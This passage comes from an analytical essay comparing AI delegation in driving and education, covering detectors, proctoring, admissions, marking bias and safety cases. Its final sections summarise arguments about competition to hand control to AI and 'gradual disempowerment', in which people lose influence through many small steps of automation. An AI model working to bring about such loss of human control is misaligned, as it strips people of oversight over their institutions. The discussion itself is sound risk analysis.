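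The result may have been weak because the state advised schools to look at high-risk students first but didn't prescribe what to do for them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. Without those records, the state couldn't learn which kinds of help worked.

Other evidence on warning systems is mixed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites an experiment in which these systems reduced both chronic absence and course failure. Perdomo and colleagues describe what appears to be the same trial, in 73 schools, but mention only a small fall in chronic absence. The trial lasted a year, which is too short to show an effect on graduation.

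Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and data about schools and districts identified students who needed help about as well as the individual scores did. The state could have sent more money and staff to those schools without labelling any child. This works in Wisconsin because its districts are so segregated, and the researchers warn against assuming it would work in a place like New York City.

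### Teachers who couldn't check their scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district used a program owned by the company SAS to compare the progress of each teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. Test progress counted for up to half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

Nine teachers and their union sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little of the scoring anyone could verify. SAS treated its methods as trade secrets, and the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for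 everyone, which could change every other teacher's score.

In school matching, too, one family's list can change where other children go. But the matching rule is public, so an official can rerun the match and explain the result. A Houston teacher, by contrast, had to trust that SAS had made no mistakes in her data or anyone else's.

The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The judge replied that, given the district's policies, "it beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score. Even an officer who wanted to check the score had no way to do so, and so couldn't protect anyone from a miscalculation.

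The judge allowed the teachers to proceed with their claim that they had no fair chance to challenge their scores, but dismissed their other claims. On one of these, he held that a district may rationally use a blunt measure of teaching. The two sides settled in October 2017, before a final ruling on the scores. The American Federation of Teachers, the teachers' national union, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

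### Software that suspects cheating

Many universities use software to look for AI-written essays. This is case routing, because the software clears most essays on its own and flags the rest for a teacher, who decides whether to accuse the student.

An AI-writing detector with a low error rate can still flag many honest students when thousands hand in work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students submit AI-written essays and the detector catches 80 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 900 honest students, about one in ten flagged students is innocent. If it flags 10% of them, more than half are. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and it noted that the 1% error rate Turnitin claimed would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

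The errors can also fall mostly on one group. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors flag predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%, so students who had written their own essays could lower their risk of being flagged by having AI revise them.

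This was a small test of early detectors, and later results are better. Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS (2024) trained detectors on a large set of GRE essays and found no bias against non-native speakers. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tried made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. A university therefore needs to know how often the detector it uses makes mistakes on its own students' writing.

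The teacher is supposed to catch the remaining false alarms, but rereading the essay may not help her. Johanna Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024) found that teachers couldn't reliably tell AI-written texts from students' own, and were overconfident about their guesses. At the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written exam answers, and markers failed to flag 94% of them. A teacher who can't tell the difference can rely only on the detector's result, which invites automation bias. She would do better to look at the student's earlier drafts or ask him to explain his argument, because both give her evidence the detector didn't have.

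### Watching students through a webcam

Remote proctoring software records students during online exams and flags suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen. In a test at the University of Twente, Laura Bergmans and colleagues (2021) had 30 volunteers take an exam and told six of them to cheat. The software, Proctorio, identified none of the six, and a person who checked the recordings caught only one. The test was small, but it suggests that a clean report is weak evidence that a student was honest.

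The flags can also be unfair. Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) found that another proctoring program was more likely to flag students with darker skin.

Institutions often don't review the sessions that proctoring software flags. In 2021 the company ProctorU stopped selling proctoring by software alone, saying that institutions reviewed only about 11% of the sessions it flagged. This figure doesn't show what happened to the other 89%. Institutions may have ignored them, in which case the flags harmed few students but also caught few cheats. Some teachers may also have treated an unreviewed flag as proof, so that students faced punishment based on the software alone. A university could prevent such punishments by requiring a named person to watch the recording before anyone contacts the student.

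### AI in university admissions

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a model called GRADE in 2013 to help select its graduate students. Its developers, Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, had trained it on the department's past decisions. Staff could spend less time on applicants whose outcome looked clear, and the developers reported that this cut total reviewing time by at least 74%. The department stopped using GRADE in 2020. A model trained on past admissions decisions, like marking software trained on human marks, can repeat past mistakes while appearing accurate.

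Newer systems concentrate on essays. For students entering in 2026, Virginia Tech replaced one of its two human essay readers with AI. A person and the AI each score an applicant's short essays, and a second person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. The university says that the AI doesn't make admission decisions. This arrangement resembles the one for tenth-grade essays in Massachusetts, and it can also miss mistakes that the person and the AI both make.

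Some evidence suggests that software can find useful information in application essays. Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise qualities such as leadership and perseverance in more than 300,000 short essays. Its ratings agreed fairly well with people's and modestly predicted who would graduate from college. But the students wrote those essays in 2008 and 2009, whereas essays submitted today may have been written by a chatbot.

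To try to deal with this problem, Caltech introduced an AI interviewer in 2025 for applicants who submit research projects. It questions them about their work in a video interview, and faculty can review the recordings. This seems a better use of AI than scoring an essay, because it gives the people making the decision something new to judge. An applicant who did the research should be able to explain it, although a nervous one may explain it badly.

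It is hard to tell whether any of these systems selects better students because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done, just as nobody learns what the defendants whom judges detained would have done if released. A university could get better evidence by choosing at random among borderline applicants, then checking whether those with higher AI scores do better.

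## Why do the benefits and harms differ between driving and education?

A human backup is weak in driving because a passenger may have only a second or two between a car's wrong decision and a crash. Crashes are fairly easy to count, though, and a taxi company usually learns within minutes that its car has hit someone. In education, a person usually has time to check the machine's decision. A university, for example, has weeks to decide on an application, but it may never find out that it rejected a good applicant. A wrong grade may also go unnoticed, and examiners may not agree on what the right grade was.

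Decisions within education also differ from one another. The table separates marking, selection (who gets a place) and discipline (such as an accusation of cheating).

| | Driving | Marking | Selection | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Often a second or two | Days or weeks before results go out | Weeks before offers go out | Days or weeks before any penalty |
| Does an error show itself? | A crash does, but a near miss may not | Rarely, unless the mark is absurd | Hardly ever, if the applicant is rejected | An innocent student knows, but missed cheating stays hidden |
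| Is there an agreed right answer? | Mostly: get there without hurting anyone | Partly, since good examiners can differ | Not on merit, only on whether staff followed the rules | Yes, but it can be impossible to prove |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Not a death or serious injury | Usually, until the student loses a place over it | Sometimes, while places remain | The penalty, but not always the damage to her reputation |
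| Who bears it? | People in the car and strangers on the road | The student, or a rival if the mark is too high | The applicant who should have got the place | The accused, or honest students if cheats escape |
| Do people adapt to the system? | Supervising drivers watch the road less | Students write for the scorer | Applicants write what they think the model likes | Cheats learn to avoid flags, and honest students may reword their work |
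| Does being judged by a person matter in itself? | Hardly | Somewhat | Often | Very much |

### What people can check, and when

Some decisions about driving leave time for review, though nobody can usefully review a car's steering as it happens. A company that runs automated cars can take weeks to decide whether they may use freeways, and officials can check that decision as carefully as an examiner would check a student's mark.

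Crashes are useful evidence because researchers can compare two crash rates without agreeing on how either driver should have steered. An exam board can only compare a machine's marks with human marks, which is expensive because human markers also make errors. If each marker is typically off by 3 marks, the board must average the marks of nine independent markers to reduce the typical error to 1 mark (3/√9 = 1), so checking 1,000 essays takes 9,000 markings.

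Selection by merit is even harder to check, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done. Deferred acceptance avoids this problem because it only applies published rules. In disciplinary cases, the student either used a chatbot or didn't, and she knows which. False accusations are therefore easier to discover than wrong marks, although her word may not convince a panel.

The people harmed also differ in how easily they can complain. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car never chose to share the road with it, but she or her family will know whom to blame. A student whose mark is too low can appeal. When a mark is too high, the person harmed may be another applicant who missed the last university place by one point and has no way of knowing about the error.

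Students may change how they write to suit an automated grader, whereas road barriers don't change in response to the cars that recognise them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses a model in which a trick raises someone's score a lot on one measure, while real improvement raises it a little on every measure. Tricks therefore help most when everyone uses the same measure. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can also game one of several systems and ignore the rest. An exam board could make tricks less rewarding by averaging scores from several different methods, provided the same trick doesn't work on all of them.

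Few passengers would feel wronged because a computer applied the brakes, but a student facing expulsion has reason to want a person to hear her, even if software would judge her more accurately. Whether a student wants a human marker depends on the work. She might want a person to read her personal essay but not care who checks her algebra.

### Ten markers or one machine

Using one machine for everyone can turn a small bias into a lasting disadvantage. Suppose a student sits ten papers, a different person marks each, and the markers' errors are independent with a spread (standard deviation) of 3 marks. Some markers are harsh and others generous, so her average over the ten papers is typically off by:

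3/√10 ≈ 0.95 marks

Now suppose one system marks all ten papers and takes 3 marks off anyone who writes as she does. Her average is 3 marks too low, and it would still be 3 marks too low after a hundred papers. In general, if the system has a bias of *b* and random errors with a spread of *s*, the typical error in an average over *n* papers is:

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

More papers shrink the *s* term but do not change *b*. If the student deserves an average 2 marks above the pass mark, she has about a 2% chance of failing with the ten human markers, assuming their errors follow a bell curve, but is certain to fail with the biased machine. The two methods have errors of about the same size on a single paper, so a trial that checks papers one at a time can miss the difference.

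The example overstates human accuracy, though, because examiners' errors are never fully independent. Examiners may share a dislike of untidy handwriting, for instance. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the typical error in her average rises to 3 × √(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 1.6 marks. A machine with a consistent bias of 1 mark would then mark her more accurately than ten examiners.

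A shared bias of this kind may already exist. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) reports on a language model that scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, written by native speakers of 11 other languages. The model, trained on 480 essays marked by people, put 78% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as human raters and was almost never off by more than one band. But within every band, it gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian.

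Some of that gap could reflect real differences in essay quality. The public data give only each essay's band, and the bands are wide. Human raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the top band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers' essays, so German speakers' essays in the middle band may also have been better on average than Japanese speakers' essays in that band. An earlier study that Gayed cites avoided part of this problem by comparing a model's scores directly with human ratings. The model scored essays from all four language groups tested higher than human raters did, and the difference was largest for German speakers.

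A single system makes such a pattern easier to find. Gayed could run thousands of essays through the same model with the same settings, which nobody could do with hundreds of examiners. Hedden and Raghavan likewise argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm. Removing it from marking can still be difficult, because an exam board couldn't fairly add a mark to every Japanese speaker's essay and would have to find which features of the writing the model was penalising.

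### A fault in every car

Errors can also be correlated on the road, when cars share software. If 300 people drive past a temporary barrier and each has a 1% chance of misreading it, about three will misread it on average. If 300 cars instead share software that misreads one in every 100 barrier designs, the average across many barriers is still three mistakes per barrier, but all 300 cars misread one barrier in 100 and none misread the other 99. The three Waymos at Burlingame may have been a small example of this.

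But one successful correction also fixes every car, whereas nobody can retrain 300 drivers overnight. If the first car's mistake is discovered quickly, the company may even be able to hold back the other 299.

An exam board can re-mark papers that were marked wrongly, as Massachusetts did when its scoring software failed, but a software update can't undo a collision. Fixing faults quickly therefore matters more in driving, while in marking, noticing a fault is harder than fixing it.

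### When everyone uses the same system

Critics of shared algorithms also worry that one system could shut the same person out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan, who mainly discuss hiring, reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether employers use one algorithm or many. Using one algorithm changes who those ten are, but it isn't necessarily more unfair.

Their reply also works for universities with a fixed number of places, but not for a pass mark, because an exam board can pass any number of students. Suppose any one marking system has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a capable student. If capable students can try three independent systems, only one in 1,000 fails all three. If all three exam boards use the same system, and it always misjudges a student's work in the same way, one in ten fails all three. But extra attempts also help students who deserve to fail. If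 they have a 10% chance of wrongly passing each independent attempt, 27% of them would pass at least once in three attempts.

Universities could also admit weaker students overall if they all chose the most accurate system. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model in which two firms each prefer a shared algorithm because it is more accurate than their own. The two firms together can still hire weaker people than if each had used its own algorithm, because two independent judgements contain more information than one judgement used twice.

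One solution is to combine several algorithms into one, which can keep that extra information, although Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure it is practical. This solution also depends on the algorithms making different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research by Bommasani and colleagues suggesting that systems built from the same components tend to exclude the same people. Averaging three essay scorers built on one language model may therefore remove less bias than an exam board expects.

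### Published advice on how much to automate

Parasuraman and colleagues advised at most moderate automation of high-stakes decisions because they worried that people would fail when they had to take over suddenly. The driving record supports this worry but not the general advice. Supervised cars are moderately automated, and they have had such failures. Waymo's cars are much more automated, yet they have crashed less often than human drivers on surface streets.

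Part of the explanation is that Parasuraman and colleagues designed their criteria for machines with human operators. They judge automation mainly by its effect on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and treat the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes as secondary. A driverless taxi has no operator on board, so it has to be judged mostly by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. The advice to choose a moderate level of automation is more plausible in marking, but mainly because an examiner has time to think and doesn't have to take over suddenly from a machine, which is the problem that prompted the advice.

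Irons and colleagues turned the research into a questionnaire with 18 criteria, such as how much the task varies, whether anyone can know the right answer, and whether workers need to keep their skills. An analyst weights the answers and adds them up. A high total is a reason for back-and-forth collaboration with AI, a medium one for a person deciding with AI's help, and a low one for full automation.

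The team tried it on nine tasks from three kinds of scientific work and found only one, photographing museum specimens, suitable for full automation. The weights are provisional, and the researchers initially gave opposite answers on about a fifth of the items.

The questionnaire treats high stakes as a strong reason to involve a person, but it doesn't ask how quickly that person would have to act or how often they would improve the decision. Irons and colleagues wrote it for office and laboratory work, so it would be unfair to criticize it for not suiting driving. The omission still matters for exam boards, because involving an examiner doesn't make a high-stakes mark safer if the examiner approves everything the software suggests. More usefully, the questionnaire asks separately whether there are social or ethical reasons for a person to decide. A university could answer yes for expulsions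 and no for multiple-choice tests, even if the software were equally accurate at both.

In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) offer a simpler rule, the "cliff-edge" principle. A person should stay in control until the machine can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then the machine should take over completely. Until then, they would use a car's sensors to help the driver, for instance by warning her when she is too close to the car in front. They make an exception for small subtasks, such as stability control, that a machine can handle without much effect on the driver's job.

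The crash data support much of this. Researchers have found no clear added benefit from Level 2 automation, while collision warning with emergency braking, which leaves the person driving, has a much better record of reducing crashes.

The argument is less convincing about when full automation becomes possible. Young and Stanton expected it to take several decades before cars could drive with no human fallback, although Waymo had been running driverless taxis since 2020. They meant a car that could handle every situation, which still doesn't exist. But a company can fully automate driving within a limited operating domain, and leave people to drive everywhere else, without waiting for such a car.

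Requiring automated cars to be perfectly reliable could also lead to more deaths if the alternative is an ordinary driver. Young and Stanton themselves cite models in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years.

They suggest the principle may apply beyond driving, but it fits slow decisions poorly. Radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial shared the work with AI without an apparent loss of accuracy, and they didn't have to take over suddenly, as a driver might.

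### High automation and high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so a device can be high on both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure, but the user chooses the picture and can tap the screen to focus on something else. He also describes a possible pain-relief pump that would calculate safe doses and let the patient ask for more when she needed it.

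He accepts that some tasks leave no time for human control. An airbag has to inflate by itself, so its makers must rely on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of the devices in use. But he thought the self-driving cars of 2020 had too little human control, and wanted cars with high levels of both human control and automation by 2040.

Having the controls isn't enough, though, because a Level 2 driver can brake at any time but may not be looking when she needs to. The design of the shared task matters too. In a 30-person experiment described in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people and a computer generating options together did worse than either working alone. This suggests a risk in giving both the same job, but it doesn't refute Shneiderman, because the camera in his example does a different job from its user.

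Waymo's record is harder to reconcile with Shneiderman's view that self-driving cars needed more human control, since nobody in the car can take over the driving. He could reply that people control the service in other ways. Passengers choose where to go, remote helpers answer questions, and the company decides which roads to use. He also imagined regional centres, like those for air traffic, that would supervise thousands of cars. But if all of this counts as control, almost any automated service has some. Shneiderman called for objective measures of control, and without them a regulator can't use his framework to determine whether a particular car has enough.

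His idea is easier to apply to marking. An examiner could settle the standard on sample essays, let the software mark the rest, and inspect any group of answers she chose. If she found it penalising short but well-argued essays, she could correct the scoring rule and have the software re-mark every paper before the results went out. Unlike a driver, she would have time to step in this way, and she would have far more influence than someone approving 400 marks an hour.

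## Which safety arguments support or oppose handing decisions to AI?

More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. The following year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued that regulators who made automated cars wait until they were nearly perfect would let many more people die. Their argument has three premises:

1. Automated cars that are only slightly safer than people would already prevent some deaths.
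2. The cars will improve faster once many people use them, because they will meet more kinds of road and weather.
3. Drivers take decades to switch to a new kind of car, so an early launch brings forward the time when most cars drive themselves.

If all three are true, regulators should allow the cars once they are a little safer than human drivers.

### What the RAND model assumes

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model for exploring this argument. The user enters assumptions about how quickly people adopt automated cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, how much extra travel they cause, and whether makers can upgrade cars they have already sold. The model uses these assumptions, rather than predictions of its own, to estimate yearly deaths with and without the cars.

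RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of US driving after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, so the cars do 80% of driving after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Launching early saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves tried.

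A rough version of the calculation shows where these lives come from. In any year:

lives saved = deaths without automated cars × their share of driving × their safety advantage

Suppose 40,000 people a year would otherwise die, and the share of driving rises steadily. When the cars do 2% of the driving and are 10% safer, they save 80 lives a year. When they do 80% of it and are 90% safer, they save 28,800. Over 50 years, different assumptions give very different totals:

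| Launch | Safety advantage over the average driver | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10%, rising steadily to 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
| 2040 | 90% from the start | 430,000 |
| 2020 | 10%, never improving | 96,000 |
| 2020, abandoned in 2025, relaunched in 2045 | As in the first row until 2025, then 90% from the relaunch | 300,000 |

In the first row, only about 57,000 of the lives saved come before 2035. Nearly all the benefit of an early launch therefore depends on the cars getting much better and people continuing to buy them.

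Waymo's record complicates the second premise, because it shows that cars can evidently improve a great deal without millions of buyers. By the end of 2024, after about 50 million driverless miles in a fleet the company owned and maintained, its cars were crashing 68% less often than human drivers. A regulator who allowed company fleets but delayed private sales might therefore slow improvement less than RAND's argument implies.

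Extra travel could also cancel the early benefit. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel more than 11% farther because of them, deaths go up. The effect on safety also depends on what form of travel the cars replace. Goodall (2021) compiled figures in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* showing that US car occupants died about 19 times as often per mile as bus passengers between 2008 and 2017. A passenger who switches from the bus to a robotaxi 80% safer than an ordinary car would still face nearly four times the risk per mile.

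RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, an automated-driving company, and says he had no influence on the work. The model is public and lets users set the assumptions, so critics can at least rerun it with their own.

### Better than which driver?

RAND's first scenario compares automated cars with the average driver, but Goodall argues that a car as safe as the average driver would be safer than a drunk driver and less safe than a sober one. He used a study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers with video and motion sensors over about 30 million miles. On average, they had 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles, including minor bumps that nobody would report. When they were sober, rested, attentive and cautious, the rate was about 1,347, or 33% lower. Attention accounted for nearly all of the difference.

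By this measure, a car 10% safer than average would have 1,818 crashes per 100 million miles. A careful driver who switched to it would raise her crash rate by 35%. Total crashes would still fall if typical drivers bought the car, but they might rise if careful drivers bought it first.

The tougher benchmark gives a careful driver a good reason not to buy such a car, but it is a weaker reason for a regulator to ban it, because the regulator also has to consider people who read their phones while driving. Current technology can also probably meet this benchmark, since Waymo's 68% is well above 33%, although the two studies define a crash differently.

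A fair benchmark also has to compare automated and human driving in the same places. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) reports that UN and EU rules both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU rule ties the criteria to the system's operating domain. Without that requirement, a company could compare a car that drives only on quiet streets with people driving everywhere.

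### Risks for people who didn't choose them

Another objection is that a fall in total deaths wouldn't be enough to justify driverless cars that protect passengers while endangering pedestrians. Pedestrians would bear a risk they didn't choose, for a benefit that goes to the passengers, who chose to ride.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Goodall gives a less extreme case in which a car saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. Both papers suggest that many people would find such results unacceptable.

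But rejecting Goodall's car would let 900 more people die, and pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either. A rule that nobody may be made worse off would block almost any change to the roads. Koopman and Widen propose a more flexible approach that treats safety as a list of limits a system has to meet. One limit could cover total risk and another the risk to pedestrians. An exam board could use the same approach if its software halved marking errors overall but doubled them for students still learning English.

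A cluster of robotaxi incidents in a poor district doesn't necessarily mean that harm has shifted there. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department were around the Tenderloin, which is small and poor. But the district also has some of the most emergency calls in the country, so more of these incidents would happen there even if robotaxis drove evenly across the city.

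### What the public will tolerate

People seem to want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. Goodall describes a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, in which half would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated cars, which is 86% lower. In an online survey of 504 people, most wanted automated cars to be at least as safe as the safest 5% of drivers.

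These answers may not predict what people will do. The rate the Tianjin group would accept from human drivers was less than a fifth of the actual US rate of 1.13, yet Americans still drive. The survey also gave people figures for US crashes that were about a quarter of the true ones.

Public anger can still undo the benefits of an early launch, even if the anger is out of proportion to the risk. In the rough calculation above, cars that people abandon in 2025 and accept again only in 2045 save fewer lives than cars that launch in 2040. Kalra made the same point in 2017 and thought the right moment to launch was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

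### How a company argues that its car is safe

RAND's model shows what might happen if a car were 10% safer, but not how to tell whether a particular car is. In 2017, RAND noted that no accepted method existed for doing this. A safety case is an attempt to provide one. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

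A company might first claim that its taxi is acceptably safe on certain city streets, day and night, except in heavy rain. It then divides this into smaller claims, such as that the car can detect a pedestrian in dark clothes in time to stop, and that it can pull over safely if a sensor fails. For each claim, the company gives evidence, such as track tests or simulations, and looks for reasons the claim might be false. For example, pedestrian tests that used only adults would not show that the car detects children.

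The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which covers products that operate without human supervision. According to UL (2023), the company must argue that it has done an acceptable mix of analysis, simulation, track tests and safe road tests, both for the first vehicle and for every software update. The standard doesn't require any particular sensor or number of test miles. Koopman and Widen write that it strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, whereas car makers following an older standard tend to check that each hazard is acceptable by itself.

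Many small risks can add up to a large one and still escape testing. Suppose there are 10,000 rare hazards, and a car meets each one on average once in 100 million miles. It will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, but 10 million miles of testing will reveal only about 950 of the 10,000. Koopman and Widen therefore emphasise what happens after launch, when UL 4600 requires the company to track signs of danger and correct problems.

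They also argue that showing a car is safe within its operating domain isn't enough, because the car also has to recognise when it has left that domain. A human driver notices a sudden downpour, but software trained on too few pictures of people in yellow clothes might not recognise a road worker, so it wouldn't detect that it needed help.

### Who checks the argument?

A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. The safety standard UL 4600 only partly limits this problem. UL states that the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and Koopman and Widen note that whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means. An independent assessor must check the safety case, but the assessor may work for the same company and looks mainly at whether the argument is complete and traceable. The company also doesn't have to publish the safety case,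 according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard.

Waymo has gone further than this minimum. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's method. Waymo (2025) later described its 12 criteria for deciding whether its cars are ready, while acknowledging that the industry has no agreed way to do this. Waymo (2025) then announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme. The audit is useful, but it is mainly evidence that Waymo follows a sound process, and the public still needs the crash data to judge whether that process works.

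### Why a good record has limits

A good crash record is direct evidence only about the software in use at the time, on the roads where it drove, so the record alone can't justify using new software or driving on new roads, as the freeway ban in California showed.

Regulators already act on some of these safety arguments. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had to approve Waymo's expansion to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and its use of a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

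Discarding the old evidence after every update would go too far, though. Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week in mid-2026, so it would need more than a year to collect the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to assess the death rate, and no version of the software is likely to last that long. A better safety case would identify what the update changed, retest those parts and explain why the rest of the evidence still applies. For example, years of data on emergency braking are still relevant if an update affects only how the car chooses a parking space.

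### A safety case for an exam marker

UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) uses road vehicles as its example, but many of its questions could apply to other autonomous systems. An exam board could adapt the method. Its main claim might be that the software marks these types of question, from these students, accurately enough to decide their grades. The smaller claims would correspond closely to those for a taxi:

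| Claim | Evidence for a driverless taxi | Evidence for an exam marker |
|---|---|---|
| It handles ordinary cases well | Crash rates compared with people on the same roads | Marks compared with the average of several examiners |
| It recognises cases it can't handle | Tests with closed lanes and sudden rain | Tests with unusual styles and unreadable handwriting |
| It fails safely | It stops without blocking an ambulance | It withholds the mark and sends the answer to a person |
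| No group carries too much of the risk | Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers | Errors by first language, disability and type of school |
| An update hasn't made it worse | Old trips replayed in simulation | Old answers marked again |
| Someone will notice a new fault | Near misses and unusual requests for help | A random sample re-marked by examiners before results go out |

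The exam board can keep every answer and test new software on exactly the same work, which gives it a big advantage over a car company. The company can replay an old trip only in simulation, because other drivers would have reacted differently if its car had moved differently.

The Massachusetts fault affected about one essay in 540. Examiners would have to re-mark about 1,620 randomly chosen essays (3 × 540) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong score from such a fault. The same protection for students still learning English would require re-marking 1,620 essays from that group alone. Examiners also have to treat a strange score as a possible fault, and someone needs the authority to delay the results. Otherwise, the board could record mistakes but not stop the wrong scores from being released.

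### Losing the skill to take over again

The arguments against delegation concern more than the error rate at launch. One is that people's skills fade without practice, as Bainbridge warned. An institution can take a decision back from a machine only if it still has people who know how to make it, so the longer the machine decides alone, the harder it becomes to stop relying on it.

Losing human skills to automation matters only where people would need those skills again. A city whose robotaxis all stop for a day can probably manage with buses and ordinary cars, but an exam board whose software fails in July needs hundreds of trained examiners within weeks.

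Keeping a person to supervise an AI may not preserve that person's skill. An examiner who approves 400 AI-assigned marks an hour isn't practising marking, and she may lose her judgement just as she would if the exam board had replaced her. The loss is easy to miss because the board's records still list an examiner. Full automation makes the loss obvious, so the board can plan for it.

The board could keep some essays for people to mark from scratch. If it set aside a random 5% of 100,000 essays, 20 examiners would mark 250 each, and their marks could also be used to check the software. This would preserve the marking standard and keep examiners who could train others. The board still couldn't return to human marking immediately, because those 20 examiners would have 5,000 essays each.

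### Competition to delegate first

Competition can lead institutions to hand decisions to AI before they know whether doing so is safe. Suppose two exam boards sell the same qualification, and delegating decisions to untested software would let either cut its fees. Both would prefer to test the software for another year, but a board that waits while its rival cuts fees will lose schools. Each knows the other faces the same pressure, so both adopt the software.

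In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues similarly worry that competing companies and countries will hand more and more control to AI systems because any that refuse will fall behind.

Competition doesn't always work this way. BMW and Mercedes withdrew their Level 3 systems when customers didn't value them enough, and Cruise's haste helped end its driverless programme. A company can lose business over a dangerous car because people hear about crashes. An exam board is much less likely to lose business over wrong marks that nobody notices, so the argument about competition is stronger for education.

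A common rule can remove competitive pressure. Ofqual's ban on AI as a sole marker applies to every exam board it regulates, so none can gain an advantage by using AI this way. That is a good reason for such a rule while the evidence is weak, even if each board would act responsibly without rivals. It is not a good reason to keep the ban once a board has produced a convincing safety case.

The same pressure affects supervision, because reviewers cost money and a board that keeps them still has a reason to make them work faster. Uber kept a supervisor in its test cars but cut the crew from two people to one. A rule that only requires a human reviewer therefore still lets organizations compete by having the reviewer do less.

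### Many small delegations

Even if every institution tests its system properly, the combined effect could be harmful. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People influence institutions partly because institutions need them to do the work.
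2. Each institution has good reasons to give AI the tasks that it does better or more cheaply.
3. As institutions do this, they need people less and have less reason to respond to them.
4. Each step is too small for anyone to feel that they must stop it.
5. People could therefore lose control of the economy and government through steps that each seemed reasonable.

In education, an exam board might automate its marking because the software is accurate. Schools could then use software to choose lessons that raise those marks, and universities could select students with a model trained on the same marks. After some years, the marking software would be trained on essays by students whom other software had taught to score well on it. Software would then be setting the standard for good writing without anyone having decided that it should, and it would be hard to say which institution should have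 refused to automate.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. Such a risk is difficult to regulate with safety cases, because each safety case covers a single system. Much of the response would have to come after the systems are in use, for instance by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

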